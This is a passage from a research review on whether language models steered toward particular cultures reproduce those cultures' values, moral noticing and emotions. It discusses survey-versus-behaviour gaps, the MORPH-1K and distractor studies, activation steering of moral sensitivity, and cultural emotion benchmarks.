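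The models endorsed values in roughly 70 to 80% of cases. If the two tasks were unrelated and each had 80% endorsements, 32% of the items would be mismatched (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). Most of the models had far fewer mismatches than that, so their statements predicted their choices to some extent. GPT-3.5 Turbo was an exception, and in 1,385 of its 1,421 mismatches it rejected a value and then chose the action that expressed it.

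Several models' stated values matched their choices less closely in African and Asian settings than in North American and European ones. For GPT-4o mini, the values with the largest gaps included being independent, choosing one's own goals and being moderate. Choosing one's own goals had the largest gap of all 56 values in the Philippines but only a small one in the United States. If the gaps are larger in the countries that steering is supposed to help, better agreement with surveys there is a weaker guide to how a model will behave.

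Some of the mismatches may not be real contradictions. In an Indian workplace setting, a model rejected "social power", which the researchers define as control over others, but chose an action in which a person makes decisions for a team, delegates tasks and enforces deadlines. Many managers who dislike dominating people would do the same. Twenty-seven annotators from nine of the countries checked a sample of 90 actions and judged that 12% didn't correctly reflect the intended value, a share nearly as high as the mismatch rate.

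The study also has no human comparison, so it can show that a model contradicts itself when it speaks for a Filipino, but not whether Filipinos would make either choice or contradict themselves as often.

### Ten models and 47 people

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, included human participants. They took 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and had two language models write an action for each of Schwartz's ten broad values. They arranged these actions into 15,000 four-option questions. In one, a mother complains that her former partner plans to take their three-year-old son to his new girlfriend's house without consulting her. The options are to insist on her rights as a parent, suggest a meeting about their earlier agreement, think about how much the boy will enjoy himself, or appeal to family traditions.

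Ten models, five from American companies and five from Chinese ones, answered these questions. They also completed the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which describes people with different values and asks respondents how similar they are to each person. The researchers then compared how highly each model rated the questionnaire's ten values with how often it chose the corresponding actions.

The models' questionnaire answers predicted their choices poorly, with an average correlation of 0.32. For 47 Americans who took the questionnaire and about 107 of the scenarios, the correlation was 0.41. With only ten values to compare, that difference is too small to be informative. A gap between stated values and choices therefore can't by itself distinguish a model from a person.

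The models differed from people mainly in being more similar to one another. In the scenarios, every pair of models correlated at 0.99 or above, regardless of which country their developers came from. Correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. Some of this variation is noise, since each person answered far fewer questions than most of the models did, and people gave the same answer to a repeated question only 69% of the time. But noise is unlikely to account for all of it.

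The average American's choices also correlated with the average model's at 0.99. The models may have learned typical American priorities, or some options may sound like better advice. For example, suggesting a meeting is a sensible reply to the mother whether or not one cares much about the value it represents. The study had no Chinese participants, so it can't show whether Chinese people would have chosen differently, and therefore whether the Chinese models misrepresent them.

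These models had no cultural persona, so their similarity shows the default behaviour that steering has to change. In a second experiment, four models correctly identified in 88.7% of cases which action fitted a given value. They did slightly worse when told to act as a person who held that value. The largest drop was 6.6%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro on achievement. This fits Wedgwood and colleagues' finding that prediction prompts usually worked better than role-play.

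### Training on ratings and testing on verdicts

The best evidence that survey changes carry over to other behaviour comes from Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*. They fine-tuned three small models to give low ratings to statements expressing one value, such as the importance of setting high standards, and to leave their other ratings unchanged. The models' ratings of new statements about that value fell by more than two points on a six-point scale.

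Nie and colleagues then tested the models on posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one post, someone who has only recently got out of debt refuses a friend a large loan. A model that gives less weight to security should be more likely to blame that person. The researchers measured how far the probability of each verdict moved in the expected direction. They count a shift of five percentage points from one verdict to its opposite as a gain of 10.

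The average gains were 5.1 for Falcon3 7B, 10.6 for Llama 3.1 8B and 18.5 for Qwen3 8B, equivalent to moving about three, five and nine percentage points of probability between opposite verdicts. The effects are real but modest given how far the ratings fell.

Conformity, which covers deference and following rules, was the clearest failure. All three models rated it lower after training, but their verdicts didn't move in the expected direction. Most of the statements about conformity described restraint, such as adhering to a rule. When the researchers rewrote them to describe actions, the gain became positive for all three models, though it was still below 4. Rewriting statements about other values to describe restraint reduced their effect.

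That failure matters for cultural steering because many differences between countries concern deference, such as whether a nephew should correct his uncle. A model could learn to give a country's answers about respect for elders and still judge the dinner as it did before. The study changed single values rather than teaching a culture's whole profile, so we can't tell from it how often this would happen.

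### The case for surveys

The strongest argument for surveys is the quality of their human data. According to Libovický, the latest wave of the World Values Survey covers 55 countries, including 1,499 people in Iran and 3,036 in China. Zhang and colleagues describe it as globally representative and point out that interviewers use local languages. Huang and colleagues' scenarios have answers from 47 Americans, and Shen and colleagues' scenarios have no human answers. A scenario may resemble real life more than a survey question does, but without answers from Iranians, it can't show whether a model represents them.

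Surveys also use the same questions for everyone, so researchers can compare countries and repeat one another's tests. Eren and colleagues defend their use of survey items on similar grounds. Without surveys, developers would have to rely on their own impressions of a country or on a model's output, either of which may be stereotyped.

Many of the faults that Khan and colleagues and Libovický found come from how researchers use surveys with models. Researchers can vary the order of options, take more samples and, because the survey's individual responses are public, check the correlations between answers. Khan and colleagues say that their results don't make such evaluations fundamentally invalid. They recommend that researchers register their plans in advance and look for changes in method that would overturn their own findings.

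Surveys of people are useful partly because what people say has some connection with what they do. Dang and colleagues found such a connection among Vietnamese participants on most topics. Libovický points out that nothing guarantees this connection in a language model, which may endorse one value when asked and write text that reflects another. Better procedure won't remove this objection. Nie and colleagues' results suggest there is often some connection, but researchers have to test for it in each case.

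Surveys are therefore more reliable for finding errors than for ruling them out. A model is wrong about Chinese people if it describes most of them as considering God very important, however well it writes about Chinese families. But it could answer that survey question correctly and still describe a Chinese family dinner poorly.

### What a survey gain supports

Better agreement with surveys can support a claim about opinions if it persists when the question format changes and also appears on questions that weren't used to produce it. A model can be said to represent a population only if the spread of its answers and the relations between them also match the population's. Few of the improvements reported for prompting, steering and fine-tuning have passed all these tests.

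Better agreement with surveys is a reason to expect a small shift in the same direction in a model's choices, at least for some values. A developer who wants a model to advise people in the uncle's town would still need to give it local dilemmas and compare its advice with what people there would say.

The evidence about noticing is much weaker, and replacing survey questions with scenarios doesn't necessarily improve it. Shen and colleagues' actions and Huang and colleagues' options already state the competing considerations, so a model only has to choose between them. The Reddit posts come closer to testing noticing, because the model has to work out what matters from a whole story, but the test records only its verdict. If a model condemned the accountant more often after training on conformity, it might have started to notice that he was correcting an older man, or it might have noticed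 this all along and started to give it more weight.

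## Can language models pick out the morally relevant features of a situation?

Recent language models can list the morally relevant features of a written case, and irrelevant details usually change the content of their lists only slightly. In an earlier test, several models did worse than people when the important facts were harder to find. Neither result shows whether a model's list is complete, or whether people in the uncle's town would make the same one. But a model needs this ability before anyone can steer it towards what a particular culture notices.

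### How test cases do the noticing

Most tests of moral ability in language models use tidy vignettes, and Kilov and colleagues describe how the writers of these vignettes pick out the relevant facts for the reader. The writers usually leave out anything that doesn't bear on the moral question, especially striking but irrelevant details such as the weather. They use verbs such as "steal", "lie" and "save", which already carry a judgement. They end by asking the reader to choose between two actions, which shows where the problem lies. Readers also expect a story to mention only what is relevant, so they assume that any detail included matters.

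In one published case, Emma reviews technology for a large online following, and a company sends her a product that she finds poor and possibly harmful to users. She must decide whether to criticise it publicly, which might damage the company's reputation, or stay silent to protect her relationship with the company. A model could list the users' safety, the company's reputation and the business relationship just by copying them from the text.

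Kilov and colleagues designed another case to be harder. Ethan volunteers for a cat rescue and visits a home to see whether a cat could live there. The day is warm, a train passes, and boxes cover the floors. Three thin children in threadbare clothes try to hug him. He reports that the home won't suit a cat, and his boss tells him not to tell anyone else what he saw. The story never mentions neglect, so a reader has to infer it from details that look no more important than the train.

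### Published cases and noisy new ones

In 2025, Kilov and colleagues tested six models on 12 published cases like Emma's and 12 new ones like Ethan's. The new cases came from an unpublished collection, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. GPT-4o rewrote them to remove loaded words and hide the relevant facts among irrelevant ones, and a moral philosopher chose the best 12.

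For each case, the models and members of the public did five things:

- listed up to five morally relevant features;
- divided 100 points among them by importance;
- gave reasons why each feature mattered;
- said what the person should do;
- named further information that might affect the answer.

Professional philosophers also answered the new cases. Separate groups of assessors, 590 for the published cases and 586 for the new ones, then compared pairs of answers and chose the better one on each of the five tasks.

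The researchers converted these choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rank competitors from pairwise contests. If two competitors score a and b, the probability that the first wins is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)). The public's answers score 0, so a model that scores 0.33 would beat them in about 58% of comparisons, and one that scores −0.35 in about 41%. The table gives the scores for listing features, with a dash where a model didn't differ significantly from the public.

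| Model | Published cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | – |
| o1 | 0.24 | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.17 | −0.14 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | −0.35 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | −0.21 |
| Llama 3.3 | – | – |

No model did significantly worse than the public on any task with the published cases. With the new cases, three models did worse at listing features, and two of them, Claude and Gemini, also did worse at weighting them. No model was significantly worse at giving reasons or reaching a conclusion. The models therefore seem to have trouble mainly with finding what matters, although none of the differences is very large.

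Four to six people answered each published case, and the researchers kept the best answer, chosen partly for its moral justifications, but they used each model's first attempt. They selected the human answers to the new cases in the same way, so selection alone doesn't explain the reversal. It does mean that Claude lost to good human answers rather than typical ones.

The cause of the reversal is harder to identify because several things changed at once. The new cases were unfamiliar as well as noisy, and different people answered and assessed them. Every score is relative to the human answers, so all the models would appear to get worse if the public happened to answer the new cases better. The rewriting wasn't thorough either. One new case is still about whether a man should follow his grandmother's request to switch off her life support. GPT-4o had also rewritten the cases it was then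 tested on, which may have helped it.

The philosophers did no better than the public on any task. Philosophical training may not help people notice what matters morally in everyday cases, or the assessors may have rewarded answers that read well, in which case the scores measure discernment only roughly. On the new cases, an average of 73% of assessors agreed with the majority in each comparison. That is only moderate agreement, because eight people choosing at random would average about 64%.

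The assessors' backgrounds matter more for questions about culture. In the published-case experiment, 69% of assessors lived in the United States or Canada, and in the new-case experiment, 73% lived in the United Kingdom. Their choices indicate whether a model notices what British and North American people think matters. The models tested are also old, and the results may not hold for newer ones.

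### The same case with and without distractions

In July 2026, Kilov and colleagues published MORPH-1K, a set of 1,000 cases that tests newer models without needing human answers. A model lists the morally relevant features of a case, then those of a version with irrelevant material added. If the model is identifying the relevant features, the two lists should have much the same content.

GPT-5.4 wrote the cases. Each one had to involve one or two of the five moral foundations, in their positive or negative form (care or harm, for example), and take place in one of four social settings, such as work or personal relationships. The researchers filtered the results with the extended Moral Foundations Dictionary (Hopp et al., 2021).

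The dictionary contains 3,270 English words. For each word, it gives the probability that people associate it with each foundation, and a sentiment score that separates virtues from vices. "Rescue" and "safe" count towards care, and "tortured" towards harm. A program can score a passage from the words in it. MORPH-1K's filter required each case to have a ratio of moral to non-moral language of at least 1 and an above-average score for the intended foundation. It rejected 318 of 4,532 cases. The researchers chose a balanced set from the rest, prioritising cases with the highest foundation scores.

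Counting words is quick and repeatable, but it can miss what is happening in a story. An account of the dinner might mention only that a young man had read out a different total, and so contain hardly any moral vocabulary. The dictionary also picks up accidental associations. For example, it links "cathedral" to degradation, presumably because people met the word in accounts of damaged buildings.

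Kilov and colleagues added three kinds of distraction:

- a short story before the case, which could be pleasant (a picnic), neutral (a morning of lectures) or unpleasant (a drunk man grabbing someone's sleeve);
- irrelevant details within the case, such as background sounds or a character's job;
- an unrelated conversation between a user and a chatbot.

To compare the lists, a separate model turns each feature into a list of 4,096 numbers, arranged so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. The program measures the cosine similarity between two features, which is a·b/(|a||b|), where a and b are their lists of numbers. It equals 1 when both point in the same direction. For each feature in one list, the program finds the closest match in the other, and then it averages these best matches:

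s(A→B) = (1/n) Σ max cos(a, b)

Here n is the number of features in list A, and the maximum is over the features b in list B. The program also calculates s(B→A), because s(A→B) can be perfect even when A is missing a feature that B has.

Features from unrelated cases are still somewhat similar because they all use moral language. The researchers therefore calculated a similarity floor for each model from 500 pairs of unrelated cases. The table compares this floor with the average similarity between the feature lists for the clean and distracting versions of the same case.

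| Model | Unrelated cases | Same case, with and without distraction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 0.63 | 0.80 |

All eight models were well above their floors with every kind of distraction. A much smaller and older model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, was at or below the average floor in several conditions, so the measure can detect a serious failure. The number of features changed significantly in 34 of the 40 combinations of model and distraction. Kilov and colleagues suggest that the models were dividing the same content into more or fewer items, but acknowledge that some changes could be moral ones the measure missed.

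### What a stable list can hide

A model could miss the same feature every time without lowering its score. For example, it might never mention that a younger man corrected an older one, with or without distractions in the case. A model that gave every case the same vague list of honesty, harm and respect would score perfectly. Kilov and colleagues accept that stability is necessary for moral sensitivity but doesn't prove it. They assume that models do well on cases without distractions, based on earlier comparisons with people.

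The measure may also miss the loss of a single feature. Suppose a model lists ten features for the clean version of the dinner and drops the order of age from the noisy one. The other nine each have a match scoring 0.87, and the nearest substitute for the missing one scores 0.60. The average is (9 × 0.87 + 0.60)/10 ≈ 0.84, compared with 0.87 if nothing had been lost. The difference is small given that scores typically varied by 0.02 to 0.05 from case to case. A useful baseline would be how similar a model's lists are when it reads the same clean case twice, but Kilov and colleagues don't report this.

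MORPH-1K was also an easier test of noticing than the 2025 cases. In the paper's example, Anika Patel wants to end a New Year ritual in which her relatives divide up the care of older family members, and to pay an agency instead. The case ends with the statement that she must decide whether respecting family structures is an obligation in itself or whether loyalty can mean changing inherited roles. The noisy version keeps every word of this. The filter favoured moral vocabulary that the 2025 rewriting had tried to remove, so a model could find the issues in either version by looking for words such as "obligation" and "loyalty".

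This probably explains some of the contrast between the two studies, though the newer models may simply be better. Testing the newer models on Ethan's story and the other 2025 cases would help separate these explanations.

It is also hard to decide which details are irrelevant. The noisy version of Anika's case adds that she is a nurse and that her mother sighs softly. Some families would think a nurse has a special duty to help with the care. The sigh may mean that Anika's plan has hurt her mother, and the Japanese parents who commented so often on background figures in cartoons might well have mentioned it. Two experts agreed almost completely that the details added to a sample of 30 cases were irrelevant, but people from other cultures might disagree, and a model could lose points for treating the sigh as relevant.

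### Distractions and verdicts

Distractions can also affect a model's verdict without changing the reasons it gives. For *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) collected the emotional stories that MORPH-1K later used, along with 30 emotional images. They drew on experiments suggesting that incidental surroundings affect people too. For example, shoppers were more helpful near a pleasant smell, and people were less helpful near a noisy lawnmower.

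The researchers put each story before a moral choice, with the word "Later" in between. The table shows how likely four models were to follow a moral rule in clear-cut cases, such as deciding whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run.

| Model | No story | Pleasant | Neutral | Unpleasant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.6% | 98.1% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.2% | 74.7% | 75.7% | 66.5% |
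| Qwen3 4B | 98.0% | 99.1% | 98.8% | 86.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 98.8% |

The paper emphasises that distractors can shift judgements by over 30%. That figure is for Llama, the most easily distracted model. About 20 points of its drop also occurred with neutral stories, so the unpleasant content accounts for roughly another nine. GPT-4.1, by far the most capable of the four models, fell by only one point. Images had much smaller effects than stories.

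Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context helped Qwen but not Llama. Letting Qwen reason before answering worked better. On a sample of 50 cases, an unpleasant story lowered its score by 7.4 points without reasoning and by 1.2 points with it. Even with reasoning, Qwen sometimes connected the story to the case, for instance by suggesting that an earlier bad experience might have put the person in a bad mood, which is a sensible prediction but doesn't justify treating someone worse.

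Shaw and colleagues also tested the models on 250 Reddit posts about personal conflicts. Without a story, Qwen gave a 48.5% probability to the verdict that the writer alone was at fault. This fell to 12.4% after an unpleasant story and 22.1% after a neutral one. Yet the moral foundations in the models' explanations typically changed by less than two percentage points.

That fits MORPH-1K's finding that distractions change little of the content of a model's list. But a classifier that labels both the uncle's embarrassment and the order of age as authority would miss a switch from one to the other. Still, the result is a reason not to use a model's verdict to infer which features it picked out, since the verdict can change for reasons that don't appear in the explanation.

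### Changing a fact that should matter

Another way to test whether a model notices a relevant fact is to change only that fact and see whether the verdict changes. Removing the guests from the dinner, for example, would change the woman's opinion of the nephew but not the man's. This can show that a fact affects a model's verdict even if the model never mentions it.

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, did this with 22 models and 302 dilemmas. In each dilemma, one action breaks a moral rule, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages. They made up to three changes to each one:

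- stating the good consequences of breaking the rule, such as preventing more deaths;
- describing the suffering that it would relieve, such as the hostages' screams;
- replacing strangers with people close to the decision-maker, such as their family.

When a change to a dilemma raised the probability that the model would break the rule, the increase was usually between 5 and 15 percentage points. Models that were stricter about the original dilemmas were just as sensitive to the changes as more lenient ones.

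Replacing "hostages" with "your family" is the clearest test of whether a model notices a morally relevant fact, because it changes the fact without drawing attention to it. The other two changes spell out a consideration for the model, much as a tidy vignette does. Sauter and Schirmer did not test irrelevant changes for comparison, which would have helped because neutral stories made Llama 3.2 much more likely to break a rule. Those stories were much longer than the changes here, so a similar effect may not explain much of the result.

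The researchers also surveyed 132 people about 20 of the dilemmas. Closeness raised people's support for breaking the rule the most, by 12.2 points, followed by suffering (10.5) and consequences (8.3). Consequences had the largest effect on most models. If these models treat the dinner the same way, they will give more weight to whether the hospital bill gets paid than to the two men being uncle and nephew.

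A model can agree with people about the original dilemmas without responding to the changes as they do. The table shows the best-aligned model from each of six providers. Agreement is the share of original dilemmas on which the model and people were both for breaking the rule, both against it or both undecided. The other columns show how well the model's shifts correlated with people's across the 20 dilemmas.

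| Model | Agreement | Consequences | Suffering | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.45 | 0.17 | −0.12 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.18 |

OpenHermes, a small older model, agreed with people about as often as random guesses among three categories would, but its shifts for consequences and suffering were the most like theirs. With only 20 dilemmas, a correlation must exceed about 0.45 to be statistically significant, and just three of the 18 do. The study is a good reason to test sensitivity separately, but it can't establish how weakly the two kinds of agreement are related.

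It also averaged everyone's answers together. The Indian and American participants in Miller, Bersoff and Harwood's study disagreed about whether people must help strangers, so replacing a stranger with a relative might affect their judgments differently. A survey that reported such groups' answers separately could provide a target for cultural steering.

### Adjusting what a model is sensitive to

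Sauter and Schirmer found that activation steering could make Llama 3.1 8B more or less sensitive to each kind of change. They built each steering direction from 106 pairs of original and altered dilemmas. They gave more weight to pairs in which the change had made the model more willing to break the rule, and no weight to the rest.

In tests on 32 other dilemmas, adding a direction increased the effect of the corresponding change, and subtracting it could cancel or reverse that effect. Steering lowered scores on tests of general ability by one to three percentage points. Written instructions to emphasise or ignore a consideration usually had less effect than steering, although telling the model to ignore consequences worked better.

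This adjustment is much more precise than moving a model along the Inglehart–Welzel map. A developer could make closeness matter more without also making the model more religious or distrustful, though Sauter and Schirmer didn't check for such side effects. They also tested it on only one small model.

The directions may represent a willingness to break rules as much as attention to a particular fact, because the researchers built them only from dilemmas where the two went together. At the dinner, closeness gives the accountant reasons both for and against speaking up. The cousin has a stronger claim on him than a stranger would, but he also owes his uncle more tact. Steering that increased sensitivity to closeness should bring out both reasons, while a general push towards breaking rules would favour speaking up.

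Every altered dilemma also states the fact meant to matter, so the results don't show whether steering would help a model find such a fact in a story like Ethan's. To test this, a researcher could add the direction for suffering while the model reads about the cat rescue, ask an open question about the visit, and count how often the model mentions the children.

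## Do models given a cultural persona reproduce that culture's emotions?

Models given a cultural persona tend to reproduce emotional patterns that several cultures share, but they often get the differences between cultures wrong. In the most detailed comparison with people, all six models portrayed white Americans as favouring emotions that connect them to others. Among the human participants, the Latin Americans had this preference but the white Americans didn't.

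This is only indirect evidence about moral noticing. If emotions hold people's attention on certain facts, as Hutton argues, a model that is wrong about a culture's emotions may also be wrong about what its members notice. But a model doesn't need to feel anything to mention the uncle's embarrassment, and it could rate shame accurately but still leave the guests out of its account of the dinner.

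### How people answered

*Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) gave six language models a survey from *Emotionally expressive interdependence in Latin America* (Salvador, Idrovo Carlier and colleagues, 2024). The earlier study compared the survey answers of 198 European Americans with those of 197 Mexicans and 203 Chileans.

Participants imagined talking with friends and family about four situations. They had succeeded in an exam or assignment, they had done badly in one, something good had happened to people close to them, or something bad had. For each situation, they rated from 1 to 6 how strongly they would show 12 emotions through gestures or facial expressions. Four were basic emotions, such as happiness, and the other eight were social:

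| | Engaging | Disengaging |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Closeness to others, friendly feelings | Pride, self-esteem |
| Negative | Guilt, shame | Anger, frustration |

One table in Bhattacharyya and colleagues' paper swaps anger and guilt, but the paper's text follows this standard classification. The textbook chapter *Basic Emotion Theory and Social Constructivist Theory* reproduces the classification from Kitayama and colleagues.

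Overall, the Latin Americans expressed engaging emotions more strongly than disengaging ones, and the European Americans did the opposite. Both groups, however, expressed closeness and friendliness more than pride and self-esteem, though the gap was larger among Latin Americans. Both also expressed anger and frustration more than guilt and shame, with a larger gap among European Americans. So the European Americans' overall preference for disengaging emotions came mainly from anger and frustration. Pride contributed most after a personal success, when both groups favored disengaging emotions, European Americans more strongly.

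Salvador and colleagues also surveyed people in Japan, who expressed positive emotions less than Latin Americans and European Americans did, but expressed guilt and shame more. Japan and Latin America are both considered interdependent cultures, so a model that made every interdependent persona warmer would be wrong about Japan.

These ratings measure what people say they would show. Someone may feel proud and hide it, so the survey is even less direct evidence of what people notice.

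### How the models scored

Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Phi 4, Mistral 7B, Qwen3 32B and a small GPT model, which appears in the paper as both 4o-mini and o4-mini. All predate the leading models of 2026, which may do better. The personas repeated the human study's recruitment criteria, such as being a Mexican citizen who was born and lives in Mexico. The Mexican and Chilean prompts were in Spanish. Each prompt asked about one emotion in one situation, and each model answered each prompt 190 times.

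A model gained a point for each human finding it reproduced, lost one for each it reversed, and scored 0 where it showed no significant difference. The paper gives the maximum as 9 but lists only eight findings, and its totals for Phi and Qwen don't match their individual results. The table therefore gives both figures. The last two columns show how the score changed in two further tests.

| Model | Reported score | Sum of listed results | Higher temperature | Latin American prompts in English |
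|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 4 | 3 | −3 | +1 |
| GPT | 3 | 3 | −1 | +3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 2 | 0 | +4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | +2 |
| Phi 4 | 2 | 0 | −1 | +3 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 1 | +1 | +1 |

A model that ignored the persona completely could score 3, and going by the sum of the listed results, none of the six models scored higher. Such a model would gain three points from tendencies that both groups share, such as expressing positive emotions more than negative ones. If it favoured engaging emotions for everyone, it would gain a point for Latin Americans and lose one for European Americans, leaving its total at 3.

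All six models favoured engaging emotions for both groups. All except Qwen also rated these emotions higher for white Americans than for Latin Americans, the reverse of the human result. Gemini and Qwen portrayed white Americans as showing more closeness and friendliness than pride and self-esteem, even after a personal success.

A shortage of text about white Americans is unlikely to explain this. Models' default survey answers tend to be closest to those of Western countries, so a model can evidently come close to a population's opinions and still misjudge which emotions its members show. At the dinner, it might portray a white American guest as having plenty of sympathy for the uncle and too little irritation at the wrong total, although we can't confirm that from the survey.

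### A narrow range of answers

The models' answers also varied much less than people's. Bhattacharyya and colleagues measured this with the effective number of ratings, exp(−Σ p log p), where p is the share of answers at each point on the scale. This number is 6 if the answers are spread equally over all six points, and about 1.4 if 90% of them are one rating and 10% are another.

The models averaged 2.79 for the United States, 3.30 for Mexico and 3.23 for Chile, while people averaged 4.94, 5.26 and 5.26. When the white American had done badly in a test, each model gave the same rating to every positive emotion on every run. Some of the gap between models and people comes from the design, which compares 190 runs of one description with about 200 people of different ages and backgrounds.

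The models' ratings also correlated more strongly with each other (0.72 on average) than with the human ratings (0.47).

### Changing the temperature, language and format

The temperature setting controls how often a model picks less probable words. Raising it barely changed how varied most models' answers were. The largest exception was Qwen, which had used only one or two points of the scale for white Americans. Its effective number of ratings for them rose by 3.4, to roughly the human level, but its alignment score fell by three points, so the added variety didn't make its answers more accurate.

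According to the paper's appendix, the GPT model allowed only its default temperature. If so, the model's one-point drop shows how much the score can change when researchers repeat the same test.

Switching the Mexican and Chilean prompts from Spanish to English improved every model's score, with GPT and Gemini rising to 6. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest that models have learned more about Latin American culture from English text than from Spanish text.

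The language of the prompts is another possible explanation. Scores changed only on comparisons between the two groups, not on comparisons of emotions within a group. In the original test, the white American prompts were in English and the others in Spanish. If models give higher ratings in English whatever the persona, white Americans would wrongly appear more expressive.

In *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5, from the Chinese company Baidu, how often they would ideally feel various emotions. They asked in both English and Chinese, and the ratings were higher in English for both excited and calm states.

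In a final test, Bhattacharyya and colleagues gave the models a persona and a situation and had them choose which of two emotions, one engaging and one disengaging, they would express more strongly. Separately, without a persona, the models chose which of two people would express an emotion more. All these prompts were in English.

| Model | Chose engaging, as Latin American | Chose engaging, as white American | Judged Latin Americans more expressive |
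|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 60.7% | 54.8% | 73.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58.7% | 45.4% | 85.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 69.6% | 54.4% | 81.6% |
| Phi 4 | 63.0% | 63.5% | 53.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 63.0% | 57.0% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 96.7% | 69.0% | 2.4% |

The researchers count a model as wrong about white Americans if it chose engaging emotions more than half the time, and by that standard only Gemini was right. The standard may be too harsh, because the human participants gave ratings and never made these choices, so nobody knows whether they would have chosen engaging emotions less than half the time. Five of the six models did choose engaging emotions less often for white Americans than for Latin Americans, which is the correct direction.

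The results for expressiveness are harder to interpret. Latin Americans were in fact the more expressive group, and four models now identified them as such. Mistral and Qwen, the only models whose ratings had matched this difference, now picked the white American as more expressive in most cases.

### Predicting what an event makes people feel

Earlier research concentrated on pride and shame. *Multilingual Language Models are not Multicultural* (Havaldar, Rai and colleagues, 2023) tested whether GPT-3 was more likely to follow an event with "I feel proud" in English and with "I feel ashamed" in Japanese. It found no consistent pattern across six scenarios, one of which was receiving an award in front of co-workers.

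They also asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 how they would feel in 19 situations, and eight volunteers rated the answers. The models' answers in Chinese and Japanese seemed less appropriate than the English answers they gave when told where they lived. Those models are now several generations old.

*CULEMO* (Belay, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) covered many more events, with 400 questions such as how someone would feel after not tipping a waiter. At least five native speakers in each of six countries answered each question, in English in the United States, Arabic in the United Arab Emirates, German in Germany, Amharic in Ethiopia, Hindi in India and Spanish in Mexico. They chose between joy, fear, sadness, anger, guilt and neutral, and the majority answer became the country's label. Depending on the pair, two countries had the same label on 29% to 55% of the questions.

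The models then had to predict the labels. With an English prompt that named the country, GPT-4 was right on 64% of the questions for Mexico, 60% for the United States and 40% for India. For Ethiopia, it scored 54% in English and 29% in Amharic. Across the models, naming the country in English often worked better than asking in the local language, especially for languages with less training text.

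CULEMO comes somewhat closer to testing noticing than the ratings survey does, because its questions contain no emotion words and the model has to infer what people would react to. In one example, parents arrange a marriage without asking their child. GPT-4 predicted anger in all six countries, but the human label was anger only in the United States and the Emirates, and neutral in the other four, including Germany. The German label is surprising, and a majority of about five annotators isn't very reliable, so some of the models' apparent errors may be errors in the labels.

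Dai, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Tears or Cheers?*, built a larger test of 10,962 items in seven languages, based on events that evoke different emotions in different cultures. They also found that asking in a culture's language didn't guarantee a culturally accurate answer. Language models suggested the events and human annotators checked them. The annotators could remove false differences, but the test is more likely to miss differences the models don't know about.

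### What people are reacting to

In psychology, an appraisal is a person's judgement of what an event means for them, including whether it helps or hinders their goals and who is responsible for it. An appraisal is closer to noticing than an emotion is, because it identifies what the person is reacting to. One guest at the dinner may be angry with the uncle for getting the total wrong and another with the nephew for embarrassing him, but CULEMO would label both reactions as anger.

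Yeo and Jaidka (2025), in *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal*, found that the models they tested could connect emotions with whether an event helped someone's goals. The models were much less reliable at connecting emotions with who was responsible, which is the difference between those two guests.

To test judgements of responsibility in two languages, Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4o and ERNIE to rate ten possible causes of a worker's constant lateness. Psychologists have found that East Asians tend to blame the individual less than North Americans do and put more weight on the group or the circumstances. Chinese prompts shifted the models' ratings in the expected direction, but only by 0.06 points on a seven-point scale for individual causes and 0.12 for collective ones.

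The same study included an open question about what the models saw in a picture, much like Masuda and Nisbett's question about the fish. The models named more objects in English (10.9 on average) than in Chinese (10.1), the opposite of the expected pattern. The count included every object, though, so the difference may reflect longer descriptions more than attention to the background.

None of this tests whether a persona reproduces a culture's appraisals. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) compares models' appraisals with people's, but all its participants lived in the United States. It also notes that people from different cultures appraise the same situations differently. A researcher could extend the study by asking people in several countries how an event made them feel and what about the event made them feel that way.

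### Assistant training or training text?

The models may prefer warm emotions because developers train chatbots to be friendly and supportive, and the models keep this manner when they play someone else. Hu and colleagues attribute the uniformly positive answers in their study to this training. When ERNIE rated in English how often it would like to feel calm, positive emotions, it gave the maximum on all 100 runs. But neither Hu and colleagues nor Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested a model from before its preference tuning, so the explanation is an inference.

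The training would have to favour warmth over self-assertion, which is plausible because annotators presumably prefer a friendly chatbot to a self-satisfied one. A general bias towards positive emotions wouldn't be enough, since pride and self-esteem are positive too.

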